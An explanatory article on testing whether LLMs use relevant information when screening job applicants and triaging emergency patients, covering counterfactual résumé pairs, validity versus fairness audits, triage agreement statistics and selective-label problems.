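# Testing whether language models use the right information when they screen job applicants and triage patients

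## What it means for a decision to rest on the right information

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then continue whatever text a user gives them. Some employers use them to shortlist job applicants, and researchers test them at triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. A model can reach the right answer using the wrong parts of a résumé or a patient's notes, so counting how often it is right doesn't show which parts it used.

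Suppose a company needs a network engineer with a security certificate. Only one of two applicants has it, and the model picks her. When someone swaps the order of the two résumés, the model picks the other applicant, because it had been choosing whichever résumé came first. Or suppose a 58-year-old woman with crushing chest pain reaches an emergency department by ambulance, and a model correctly marks her as high-risk. If the note instead says that her daughter drove her in, the model rates her as able to wait, even though her symptoms are the same. An evaluator who had seen only the original two decisions would have judged both correct. But the hiring model could reject a qualified applicant whose résumé comes second, and the triage model could delay care for a heart attack patient who arrives by car.

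### How an LLM reaches a decision, and where

An LLM makes a decision by predicting text. The operator writes a prompt with instructions, the case (such as a job description and two résumés, or a nurse's note) and a request for an answer in a fixed form, such as a letter, a score out of ten or an urgency level. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model uses all of them to compute a probability for every possible next token. If the letter A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3, a program that always takes the most likely token shortlists A, while one that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities shortlists A about seven times in ten.

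Unlike a paper form that awards points only for degrees and years of experience, an LLM can be influenced by anything in its prompt. The applicant's name, the order of the résumés, a hobby in the last line and the certificate that the job requires all enter the same calculation, and any of them can change the probability of a given decision. An instruction to consider only qualifications may help, but it doesn't remove the name or the hobby from the prompt.

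In hiring, the model, its prompt and its output format together form a screener, which filters or ranks applications. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) repeat an estimate that roughly 90% of employers rely on AI tools for this, though they qualify it with "allegedly" and the figure is not specific to LLMs. They also suspect that many small companies and government agencies use general-purpose LLMs for hiring without adapting them. Nobody has reliable numbers because businesses keep their practices secret. In emergency care, a triage nurse quickly decides who needs treatment at once and who can wait. A model could suggest an urgency level from the nurse's note, or choose which of two waiting patients should go first.

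### The Emergency Severity Index

Most American triage nurses use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale that the emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel developed in the late 1990s. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use it.

| Level | What puts a patient there | Example |
|---|---|---|
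| 1 | Needs an immediate lifesaving intervention | No pulse, or unresponsive |
| 2 | High-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Signs of a stroke; fever during chemotherapy |
| 3 | Stable, and will need several types of resource | Blood tests and a chest X-ray |
| 4 | Stable, and will need one type of resource | A cut that needs stitches |
| 5 | Stable, and will need none | A prescription refill |

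The nurse first checks whether the patient qualifies for level 1, then level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the visit will require. A blood count, an electrolyte test and a clotting study count as one resource because all three are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Oral medication, crutches and a tetanus shot do not count as resources. The nurse then checks vital signs. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to consider moving the patient to a more urgent level.

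The ESI is convenient for testing models because it comes with a list of things that should not affect the level. The Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses to disregard how the patient arrived, since some level 1 patients come by private car and parents carry sick infants in. A patient with dangerously low blood sugar is level 1 even if a quick recovery and discharge are likely. Crowding should not count either, and the association stresses this because nurses had been lowering levels when beds were short. Nurses do not apply the scale very consistently, and their accuracy was 59% in studies the association cites. So the level in a patient's record is some evidence of the right answer, but a model that disagrees with it may be correct.

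### Relevant inputs, irrelevant inputs and paired cases

An input is relevant if it should affect the decision because it bears on job performance or medical need, and irrelevant if it should not. Relevance depends on the task. A driver's license, for example, matters for a courier but not for a translator. Castleman and colleagues formalize this by assuming that, for any given job, each attribute of a candidate belongs to exactly one of two sets, relevant or irrelevant. They acknowledge that this scenario is idealized.

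Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, describe a case that is hard to place on either side of the division. Two patients have similar clinical measurements, but they live in different parts of town and have different insurers, and only one works in dust all day. Where people live and the work they do can reveal something about their health, so it might be sensible to give those fields some weight. In another population the same fields might predict nothing, so the name of a field isn't enough to decide whether it should count. Such fields can also be proxies, inputs that track a protected attribute such as race even though the model never sees the attribute.

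The basic tool for finding out what a model uses is the counterfactual pair: two versions of a case that differ only in the input under test. The ambulance note and the car note above are a counterfactual pair. When the input is irrelevant, the decision should stay the same, and that is invariance. When the input is relevant and the change is large enough to matter, the decision should change, in the right direction, and that is sensitivity. (Medicine also uses "sensitivity" for the proportion of true emergencies that a test catches; "catch rate" is a less confusing name for that.)

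A model needs to respond to relevant information and ignore irrelevant information. If it puts every patient at level 3, its decisions won't depend on whether they arrived by ambulance, who insures them or how their notes are worded, but it will also leave someone in cardiac arrest in the waiting room. A model that reacts to everything will respond to a typing error as well as a falling oxygen level.

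The two cases in a pair can differ in a relevant detail and still call for the same decision. A pulse of 85 instead of 80 is no reason to move an adult up a triage level, and a patient with no pulse is level 1 whatever else the note contains. An unchanged decision can also hide a change in the model's probabilities. If a different hobby lowers the probability of choosing an applicant from 0.9 to 0.6, she still gets the interview, but in a closer contest the same drop of 30 percentage points would have lost it for her. The average of such shifts over many pairs is a measure of the model's reliance on the input.

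### Why accuracy and fairness do not settle the question

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using a decision or score for its stated purpose. A fairness audit instead tests whether decisions or errors differ across demographic groups. Most research on bias in LLM hiring has tested for these differences, and Castleman and colleagues consider the neglect of validity a blind spot.

A good fairness result or accuracy figure is not necessarily even partial evidence that a model uses the right inputs. Each row of the table describes a screener assessing one particular pool of applicants. The screener is "accurate" if it picks the applicants who are in fact best suited, has "equal rates" if it selects the same share of each group, and uses the "right inputs" if its choices are based on job-relevant qualifications.

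| Screener and pool | Accurate | Equal rates | Right inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows qualifications; the groups are equally qualified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follows qualifications; one group holds more of them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Picks the first résumé; the better one happens to come first, for both groups alike | Yes | Yes | No |
| Picks by zip code; the best applicants, mostly from one group, live in one district | Yes | No | No |
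| Demands ten years' experience where three would do; the groups have equal experience | No | Yes | Yes |
| Makes the same demand; one group has longer careers | No | No | Yes |
| Selects at random | No | Yes | No |
| Picks by the sound of the name | No | No | No |

A screener that chooses at random between two applicants from different groups picks each with probability 1/2. In the long run the groups' selection rates are equal, so the ratio between them is 1, which is a perfect score. But the screener has no validity, because it picks the better-qualified applicant only half the time.

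Conversely, a screener can apply a job's requirements exactly as written and still be flagged by a fairness audit. Suppose a job requires a license held by 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in another. If the screener shortlists everyone with the license and no one else, its selection-rate ratio is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, and an audit will flag it. The flag is useful because someone should ask whether the job really needs the license.

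Accuracy misleads in tests of actual models as well as in made-up tables. In a simulated patient-ranking task, Wu and Xiao found that four LLMs gave weight to fields that predicted nothing, and that ranking accuracy did not consistently track how much weight they gave those fields.

### Selection-rate ratios and validity evidence in law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a fairness audit, called a bias audit, of any automated tool they use to screen candidates for hiring or promotion, and to notify the candidates. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category, then divides it by the rate of the category that the tool selects most often, a test the random screener would pass. The National Law Review's *NYC DCWP Adopts Rules to Implement Law Governing Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) gives July 5, 2023 as the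 date enforcement began. The law is in force, but the State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) jointly with three other federal agencies. The Guidelines set out how an employer can show that a selection procedure is related to the job. They also contain the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The license example, at 67%, falls below this threshold. An employer needs a validity study only where there is adverse impact, so even a lottery would never need one,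 because it has no adverse impact.

The Guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), in which its Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional but acknowledged that they are still in effect. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, which is much easier than validating it with a study. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2026) then removed the Guidelines from the federal government's own personnel rules but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related.

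On October 16 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review that would rescind the interpretive parts of its version of the Uniform Guidelines, with a projected effective date in January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Until a final rule takes effect, the EEOC's version still applies to private employers. Even after rescission, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act would still require an employer whose selection procedure causes a disparate impact to show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

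### Kinds of validity

The kinds of evidence the Guidelines describe come from the psychology of testing and do not depend on the Guidelines' legal status.

Evidence of content validity should show that a procedure's content is representative of important aspects of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. For an LLM screener, one would check whether the qualifications it is told to look for are the ones the work demands. Evidence of criterion-related validity should show statistically that scores predict or correlate with important elements of job performance, such as sales or supervisors' ratings. For a triage model, the counterpart might be whether the patients it placed at level 2 went on to need intensive care. Evidence of construct validity should show that the procedure measures an underlying trait that matters for success in the job, such as conscientiousness. An ESI level also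 has an underlying construct, the patient's physiological stability and risk of getting worse.

All such evidence applies to a particular use. Under the EEOC Guidelines, evidence good enough to justify a pass/fail screen may be too weak to justify ranking people with the same procedure. This matters for LLM screeners because an employer can switch a model between the two uses by changing a line of the prompt.

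In psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits and abilities, a measure has discriminant validity if it does not correlate strongly with measures of things it is supposed to be distinct from. If scores on a teamwork test rise and fall almost exactly with scores on a vocabulary test, the teamwork test is probably measuring vocabulary.

Recent LLM papers use two of these terms in narrower senses, which can mislead readers who know the older ones. Castleman and colleagues construct pairs of résumés in which one applicant is better qualified by design, and they define criterion validity as the proportion of pairs in which the model picks that applicant. They report 0.96 for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, meaning that it chose correctly in 96% of the pairs. A personnel psychologist might mistake this for a correlation with job performance, far higher than selection tests achieve,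 but the score uses no data on job performance. In the terms above, it measures sensitivity to the qualifications in the job description, which is arguably closer to content validity than to criterion validity. Castleman and colleagues caution that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for real-world validity.

Castleman and colleagues define discriminant validity as the proportion of equally qualified pairs on which the model abstains, meaning it declines to prefer either candidate. This measure is meant to test invariance, but it is stricter than that. A screener that settles every tie with a fair coin scores zero, even though names, hobbies and everything else on the page have no effect on the coin flip. For screeners that have to name a winner, they instead compare selection rates between groups, and the coin-flipping screener scores perfectly on that measure.

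## Comparing model decisions with human judgments and later outcomes

Researchers usually test a model by taking cases that someone has already judged, giving the model the same text, and counting how often it gives the same answer. They call the person's recorded answer a reference label. Hospitals and recruiting platforms have thousands of labeled cases, so the test is easy to run on a large scale.

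### What a reference label records

A label may record someone's opinion of a case, a decision someone made about it, or an event that followed.

| Label | What it records | Why it can be wrong or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Triage level | One clinician's judgment soon after arrival | Clinicians make mistakes and disagree |
| Expert panel's verdict | Specialists' opinion of a written case | The panel never sees the patient |
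| Hospital admission | A later decision by hospital staff | Hospitals differ in whom they admit |
| Intensive care or death | What happened to the patient | Prompt treatment can prevent it |
| Recruiter's rating | An opinion of a résumé | Recruiters disagree, often about vague criteria |
| Past interview or hire | An employer's decision and, for a hire, the applicant's acceptance | The employer may have chosen badly |
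| Job performance | How someone did at work, often in a supervisor's opinion | It exists only for people the employer hired |

Later outcomes are not always better labels than human judgments. For example, if a level 1 patient with low blood sugar recovers and goes home the same day, a test that uses hospital admission as its label counts the level 1 rating as a mistake.

The choice of label can greatly change a model's score. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods on practice cases from the ESI handbook, Korean hospital records that three experts had relabeled in hindsight, and American records with the nurse's original level. With a plain prompt, the LLM matched 79% of the handbook labels, 52% of the Korean labels and 57% of the nurses' levels. Asking it to reason step by step raised agreement with the handbook to 81% but lowered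 agreement with the nurses to 51%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the drop is partly due to errors in the nurses' labels, which would mean that some of the model's correct answers were marked wrong. But the nurses' records also contain less clinical information, which could explain the drop instead.

### Accuracy, undertriage, overtriage and kappa

Exact accuracy is the share of patients for whom the model's triage level matches the label. Undertriage is the share it rates as less urgent than the label, and overtriage is the share it rates as more urgent. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison a Canadian triage test by Franc and colleagues, in which accuracy was 47.5%, undertriage 13.7% and overtriage 38.7%. If the undertriage and overtriage figures were swapped, accuracy would stay the same, but nearly three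 times as many patients would wait too long.

Studies count undertriage differently. A review of AI tools in general practice, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, reports rates from 2% to 17.2%. The study with the lowest rate counted only errors that could cause harm, which may explain part of the gap.

Some matches are due to luck. If clinicians put 60% of patients at level 3, a model that puts everyone at level 3 is right 60% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

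κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed share of matches. C is the share expected if the model assigned each level as often as it does now, but to patients at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect. It is 0 for the model that always answers 3, because A and C are both 0.6.

Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike, although confusing triage levels 1 and 5 is much worse than confusing 3 and 4. Triage studies therefore often use quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 − D/E. D is the average squared distance, in levels, between the model's answer and the label, so a one-level miss counts as 1 and a four-level miss counts as 16. E is the average expected if the model's answers were shuffled at random among the patients.

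### Two large triage studies

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs on the records of 39,375 patients from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. It compared the models' ESI levels with those that 25 emergency physicians had assigned at the time.

| Model | Exact accuracy | Weighted kappa | Average shift in levels (minus means more urgent) |
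|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 59.4% | 0.467 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.465 | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.402 | −0.46 |
| Qwen | 36.7% | 0.304 | −0.67 |
| Grok | 34.2% | 0.261 | −0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.258 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.176 | −0.15 |

(The study's abstract gives 61.7% as the best accuracy, which doesn't match its own results table.)

Gemini and GPT-5 Instant are only 3.5 percentage points apart on accuracy, but Gemini's kappa is much higher. Its squared distance from the physicians' answers was 46.5% smaller than shuffled answers would give, compared with 17.6% smaller for GPT-5 Instant.

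DeepSeek's lead is partly due to Nedos and colleagues excluding answers in an unusable format. DeepSeek produced the most of these, for 9.6% of patients, and counting them as failures would lower its accuracy to about 54%. The physicians also had an advantage because they could see the patient, while the models received the patient's age, symptoms, and any recorded vital signs and level of consciousness.

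The same models had to predict whether each patient needed admission. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted, which looks dangerously low, even though its triage levels were slightly more urgent than the physicians' on average. Judged by triage levels alone, the model would look a little too cautious.

In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (2026), Narang, Addo and colleagues asked an easier question about more patients. They took 228,104 visits to two Californian children's hospitals, matched them at random into 114,052 pairs with different ESI levels, and had GPT-5-mini pick the more urgent child in each. It agreed with the clinicians in 73% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy generally rose with the difference in urgency:

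| More urgent child | Other child at level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Level 2 | – | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Level 3 | – | – | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Level 4 | – | – | – | 0.70 |

Half of all pairs consist of a level 3 child and a level 4 child, one of the hardest comparisons in the table. If the ten kinds of pair were equally common, the same model would score about 0.81.

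Narang and colleagues then used later events instead of the ESI level as the standard for comparison. Among pairs in which the hospital admitted only one child, the clinicians' levels indicated that child in 91% of pairs and the model chose that child in 85%. For longer stays in intensive care and for death within 30 days, the model did at least as well as the clinicians' levels, although only 217 pairs included a death. So the clinicians weren't necessarily right in the 27% of pairs where the model disagreed with their ESI levels. Doctors write these notes after triage, so the model may have read things the triage nurse didn't know. The researchers tried to limit this by using only four sections of each note, including the chief complaint and the triage vital signs.

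### Base rates

The base rate is the share of cases that have a given label, and a rule that gives every case that label will have an accuracy equal to the base rate. Cai and colleagues wrote 50 short urology cases and had two specialists decide whether each patient should go to an emergency department immediately, see a doctor routinely, or stay at home. A third specialist settled disagreements. Six LLMs answered every case three times, and their overall accuracy was 89.11%.

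Of the 50 cases, 25 required immediate emergency evaluation. Sending everyone to the emergency department would therefore score 50% and miss no emergencies, but 25 people would go unnecessarily. Catching nearly every emergency in this test is thus not impressive by itself, although ChatGPT Health undertriaged 51.6% of emergencies in another study that Cai and colleagues cite. The models had more trouble identifying who could stay at home, recognizing between 51.5% and 87.9% of those cases, depending on the model.

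Half of the study's cases were emergencies, which is also unlike ordinary life. The model Kimi 3.0 sent 98.67% of the emergencies to the emergency department and kept 98.67% of the other cases out of it, so about 99 of every 100 cases it sent there were emergencies. If only 2 in 100 users had a real emergency and the model's error rates stayed the same, that number would fall to about 60.

Agreement between LLMs and human raters varies widely across triage studies. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites kappas from 0.125 to 0.899. The studies differ in their models, cases and labels, so a kappa from one of them is weak evidence of how a model would perform in another hospital.

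### Recruiters' ratings and hiring records

Recruiters' ratings may be a worse standard than triage levels. *Resumes for Selection* (Zhang, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared recruiters' ratings of résumés with later job performance and turnover for 40 nurse applicants in the United States and 204 sales applicants in China. The correlations were around 0.04 to 0.07, and none was statistically significant. Even at 0.07, the ratings account for only about half a percent of the variation in the outcome. The nurse sample is too small to be conclusive (even a correlation of 0.3 would not have been significant), but the larger sample gave a similar result. A screener that copied these recruiters exactly would have barely predicted who would do well.

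Labels also depend on who supplies them. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) used three LLMs as stand-ins for recruiters, and they were not unanimous on 39% of résumés. Real recruiters might disagree more or less often, but a screener's measured accuracy would still depend on whose verdicts the researchers treated as correct.

Hiring studies often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,759 pairs of a résumé and a job description from a public dataset that labels each pair as a fit or not. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.647 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.636. At the study's cutoff, GPT-6.1 Sol rejected 54% of the pairs labeled as fits. Both models are capable, so poor labels are at least as plausible an explanation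 for the low AUCs as poor judgment.

Ul Haq and colleagues also tested Laya, a small model that outputs probabilities instead of text. About 60% of the résumés in its top fives were fits, only slightly above the base rate of 57% that picking at random would give.

Past decisions by employers are another source of labels. For *RecruitBench*, a Stanford project, Sood collected data on 1,594 candidates whom recruiters had put forward for 18 startup jobs, and asked GPT-5.2 to predict who reached an interview. Its AUC was 0.62, rising to 0.685 when the prompt also included similar candidates who had been successful and a persona based on a conversation with the hiring manager. The model may have understood the job better or picked up the manager's tastes, and the AUC can't distinguish between these explanations because either would improve predictions of who was interviewed. The share of candidates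 interviewed also varied by job, from 12% to 53%. Because Sood calculated the AUC across all jobs together, a system could beat 0.5 just by giving higher scores to candidates for jobs with high interview rates, even if it couldn't distinguish between candidates for the same job.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Match Score, a specialized hiring model, outperformed LLMs. On about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs, Match Score reached an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 for the best LLM. Candidates were labeled positive if they got at least as far as a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. The researchers work for Eightfold.ai, which makes Match Score, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Match Score had also learned from earlier hiring data, while the LLMs were given no examples,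 so it had an advantage in predicting employers' decisions. If any of those employers saw Match Score's results while choosing whom to interview, their choices would partly reflect those results.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody knows

A company that rejects an applicant never finds out how she would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes it as

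Y = Z × Y*

In hiring, Y* is 1 if the applicant would succeed and 0 if she would fail. Z is 1 if the employer selected her and 0 if not. Y is the recorded outcome, which is 0 for every rejected applicant, whatever her Y*. Treating those zeros as failures assumes that the employer never rejects an applicant who would have succeeded.

The model's true success rate remains uncertain even if the evaluation leaves out applicants the company didn't interview. Suppose a model would interview 100 people, and the company interviewed 40 of them and hired 20. Had the company interviewed the other 60, it might have hired none or all of them, so the model's true success rate is between 20% and 80%.

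Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, dealt with this problem at a Fortune 500 company, using statistical models that predict from résumés who would be hired after an interview. They tried three approaches:

1. They looked only at applicants who had received an interview. Those with high model scores were much more likely to get the job, while the human screeners' preferences had almost no relation to who did.
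2. They gave extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the rejected ones. If the company interviews one in five people with a certain profile, each of them counts five times. By this estimate the company would hire 32% of the applicants chosen by one model and 27% of those chosen by another, compared with 10% of those chosen by its own screeners.
3. They used the fact that the company assigned applicants to screeners at random. If screeners could spot talent that the data didn't capture, the few applicants chosen by strict screeners should do better than the many chosen by lenient ones. They didn't.

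The second approach works only if screeners don't act on information missing from the record. That assumption is reasonable for this company, where screeners mostly saw the same résumés as the researchers. It would be much less reasonable in an emergency department, where a nurse can see that a patient is gray and sweating. The approach also can't assess kinds of applicants whom the company never interviews. Being hired is still the company's decision rather than a measure of job performance, and Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small subset of the people hired.

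Triage records also show only the outcome of the decision that was made. If a patient was seen in ten minutes, her record can't show what would have happened if she had waited three hours.

### Different inputs, same score

Even a perfect set of labels wouldn't show which inputs a model used. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are high-risk, and 18 of them arrive by ambulance, as do 2 of the other 80. A model that labels patients high-risk based only on whether they arrived by ambulance gets 96 of 100 right. Its kappa is about 0.88, which is "almost perfect" on the scale that Nedos and colleagues use, even though the ambulance is an irrelevant input. In a town where only 8 of the 20 high-risk patients come by ambulance, the model would catch 40% of them instead of 90%. A larger sample from the first hospital wouldn't reveal the problem, because ambulance arrival and the relevant inputs would still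 usually give the same answer.

Breaking the results down by group can suggest what information a model relies on. GPT-5-mini agreed with clinicians 89% of the time when they had rated an infant as more urgent than an adolescent, but only 52% of the time when they had rated the adolescent as more urgent. The model may favor younger children, but the gap could also arise because infants come in with different complaints. Only counterfactual pairs that differ only in age could show whether age caused the gap.

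Clinicians tend to rate young children as too urgent and older children as not urgent enough, so a model that makes the same errors matches their labels more often. Narang and colleagues note that their test may therefore understate how strongly the model favors younger children.

A model's decisions can also match human judgments or later outcomes because those were in its training data. Castleman and colleagues note that it is hard to find a large set of résumés that has a known correct ranking and was not used to train LLMs.

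### Why outcome data remain necessary

Evaluators can test models on constructed cases instead of old records, but they then have to decide the right answers in advance, based on their own assumptions. In a constructed pair of résumés, the applicant with the certificate is better because the evaluator assumes that the certificate matters. Zhang and colleagues found that real résumés contain little about the quality of someone's experience or past performance, so a screener could respond correctly to every listed qualification and still fail to predict who will be good at the job. Similarly, cases built from the ESI handbook can show that a model follows the handbook, but only patient data can show whether the handbook's thresholds identify the patients who get worse.

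Sood's project shows how much results on artificial résumés can differ from results on real candidates. It included 26 artificial résumés, some of them stuffed with keywords or irrelevant prestige. The system reached an AUC of 0.98 on these but only 0.685 on the real candidates. The real task was harder because recruiters had already removed the obvious mismatches and employers' decisions are noisy. Still, the 0.98 alone would have been a very misleading measure of how well the system predicts interviews.

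Experiments can produce better outcome data than old records. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, 2025) describes two experiments at a recruitment platform, one of which randomly varied whether recruiters saw a report from an AI interview. In both, shortlisted candidates then had a final interview with a person who didn't know how they had been chosen. Candidates shortlisted with the AI interview information passed 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone. The standard errors were 8.5 and 11.8 points, so the true effect could be much smaller. Three quarters of those invited to the AI interview didn't complete it, and the outcome was again an interviewer's opinion rather than job performance.

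## Adding or removing information that should change the decision

An evaluator can write two résumés that are identical except that one includes an extra qualification the job asks for. A screener that prefers the résumé without it has made a mistake, which the evaluator can identify without a recruiter's rating or a performance review. With two real applicants, nobody can say for certain who would have done the job better. Castleman and colleagues tested LLM screeners with such pairs of résumés. Triage researchers have tried something similar by adding vital signs to a patient's symptoms or changing one vital sign, although it is harder to say how a model should respond to those changes.

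### Résumé pairs with a known better candidate

Castleman and colleagues started from 186 job descriptions in 25 categories, mostly technology and sales jobs, which they took from the recruiting platform Greenhouse. They built test cases from each description as follows:

1. An LLM lists the required and preferred qualifications. For a network engineer, the required ones might be three years' experience, a security certificate and work with firewalls, and the preferred ones Python and cloud computing.
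2. An LLM writes a base résumé that has every required qualification and no preferred ones.
3. It writes weaker résumés by removing k required qualifications at random, and stronger ones by adding k preferred qualifications, where k is 1, 2 or 3. With k = 1, the weaker engineer might lack the certificate and the stronger one might know Python.
4. To make ties, it rewords the base résumé without changing the qualifications. The two copies get names, or awards and memberships, that suggest different races or genders.
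5. The model under test sees two résumés in random order with the job description. It writes a sentence or two of justification, then answers "first", "second" or "ABSTAIN".

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a set of résumés so that the results would not depend on one model's writing. The full test has 6,809 pairs, of which 2,361 have a stronger candidate and 4,448 are ties.

Two axioms supply the right answers. For a given job, let R(c) be the set of relevant attributes that candidate c has.

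- **Strict preference:** if R(c) ⊃ R(c′), then c ≻ c′. A candidate who has all of another's relevant attributes and at least one more is the better candidate.
- **Indifference:** if R(c) = R(c′), then c ∼ c′. Candidates with the same relevant attributes are equally good.

As formulas, criterion validity (correct selection) and discriminant validity (abstention on ties) are

Correct selection = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[P(c⁺, c⁻) = c⁺]

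Abstention on ties = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[P(a, b) = ⊥]

S is the set of unequal pairs, with c⁺ the stronger candidate and c⁻ the weaker one. E is the set of ties between candidates a and b. P is the model's answer, and ⊥ means it abstained. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so each formula is a proportion of pairs.

### Metamorphic and mutation testing

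The method borrows from two techniques that programmers use to find bugs. One is metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues proposed in 1998 for programs whose answers are hard to check. Suppose a navigation program gives 412 km as the shortest distance between two cities. Checking that directly would mean examining every route. But if all the roads are two-way, the shortest route back must also be 412 km, so a different answer for the return trip reveals a bug even if nobody knows the true distance. Programmers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. The relation for résumés is that a candidate who gains a relevant skill must beat the same candidate without it.

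Mutation testing checks a program's tests rather than the program itself. A programmer makes altered copies of the program, called mutants, by adding small faults such as replacing "more than" with "at least", then runs the existing tests on them. A test "kills" a mutant if it gives a different result from the one it gave for the original. Some mutants are equivalent, meaning that their code looks different but always does the same thing as the original, so no test should kill them. In the hiring version, the base résumé corresponds to the program, the edited résumés are the mutants and the LLM is the set of tests. The LLM should kill the mutants that gained or lost a qualification, but not the reworded ones.

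Passing a metamorphic test is only weak evidence that a program works. A navigation program that gave a distance of 0 km for every trip would pass the return-trip test. A program that only counted the phrases each résumé shares with the job description would probably do well on the unequal pairs, because the added and removed qualifications come from that description.

### Results for nine models

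The nine models that Castleman and colleagues tested were released between July 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini) and late summer 2025 (GPT-5 and DeepSeek 3.1), so all are now more than a year old. The table gives the proportion of unequal pairs in which each model picked the stronger candidate.

| Model | k = 1, Claude's résumés | k = 1, Gemini's résumés | k = 3, Claude's résumés | k = 3, Gemini's résumés |
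|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

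When a pair differs in three ways, most models nearly always choose correctly. When it differs in only one, even Claude Sonnet 4 fails about a tenth of the time. Castleman and colleagues suspect that applicants for competitive jobs often differ in only one way, so that a screener handling hundreds of thousands of applications could wrongly turn away thousands of people.

The models also chose correctly less often when the qualification appeared only in the summary at the top of the résumé (about two-thirds of the time) than when it appeared in the body (83%). However, the summary-only group had just 28 pairs, and almost all the qualifications in it were soft skills such as curiosity.

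Llama 3.3 70B does better than guessing at k = 1, although its score looks no better than the 0.50 that guessing without ever abstaining would get. This is because the score counts an abstention as a failure. The next table separates abstentions from wrong answers for the Llama models, averaged over k, on software jobs and two other sets of cases.

| Model and cases | Picked the stronger | Abstained | Picked the weaker |
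|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, software jobs | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, software jobs | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, nurse practitioner jobs | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, nurse practitioner jobs | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real résumés | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, real résumés | 43% | 57% | 0% |

(The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%. The study's formula defines these abstentions as a share of errors, but the published figures fit only if they are shares of all pairs.)

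On software jobs, the two models' scores are almost the same, but Llama 3.1 8B picks the weaker candidate seven times as often as Llama 3.3 70B. When the larger model names a winner, it is right 97% of the time, against 84% for the smaller one. An employer whose recruiters review every abstention would therefore do much better with the larger model, though they would have to review a quarter of the pairs. If the employer's software settled abstentions by coin toss instead, the employer would get the stronger candidate in 85% of software pairs with the larger model and 80% with the smaller one. With the same coin toss on the real résumés, the smaller model would do better, at about 77% against 72%.

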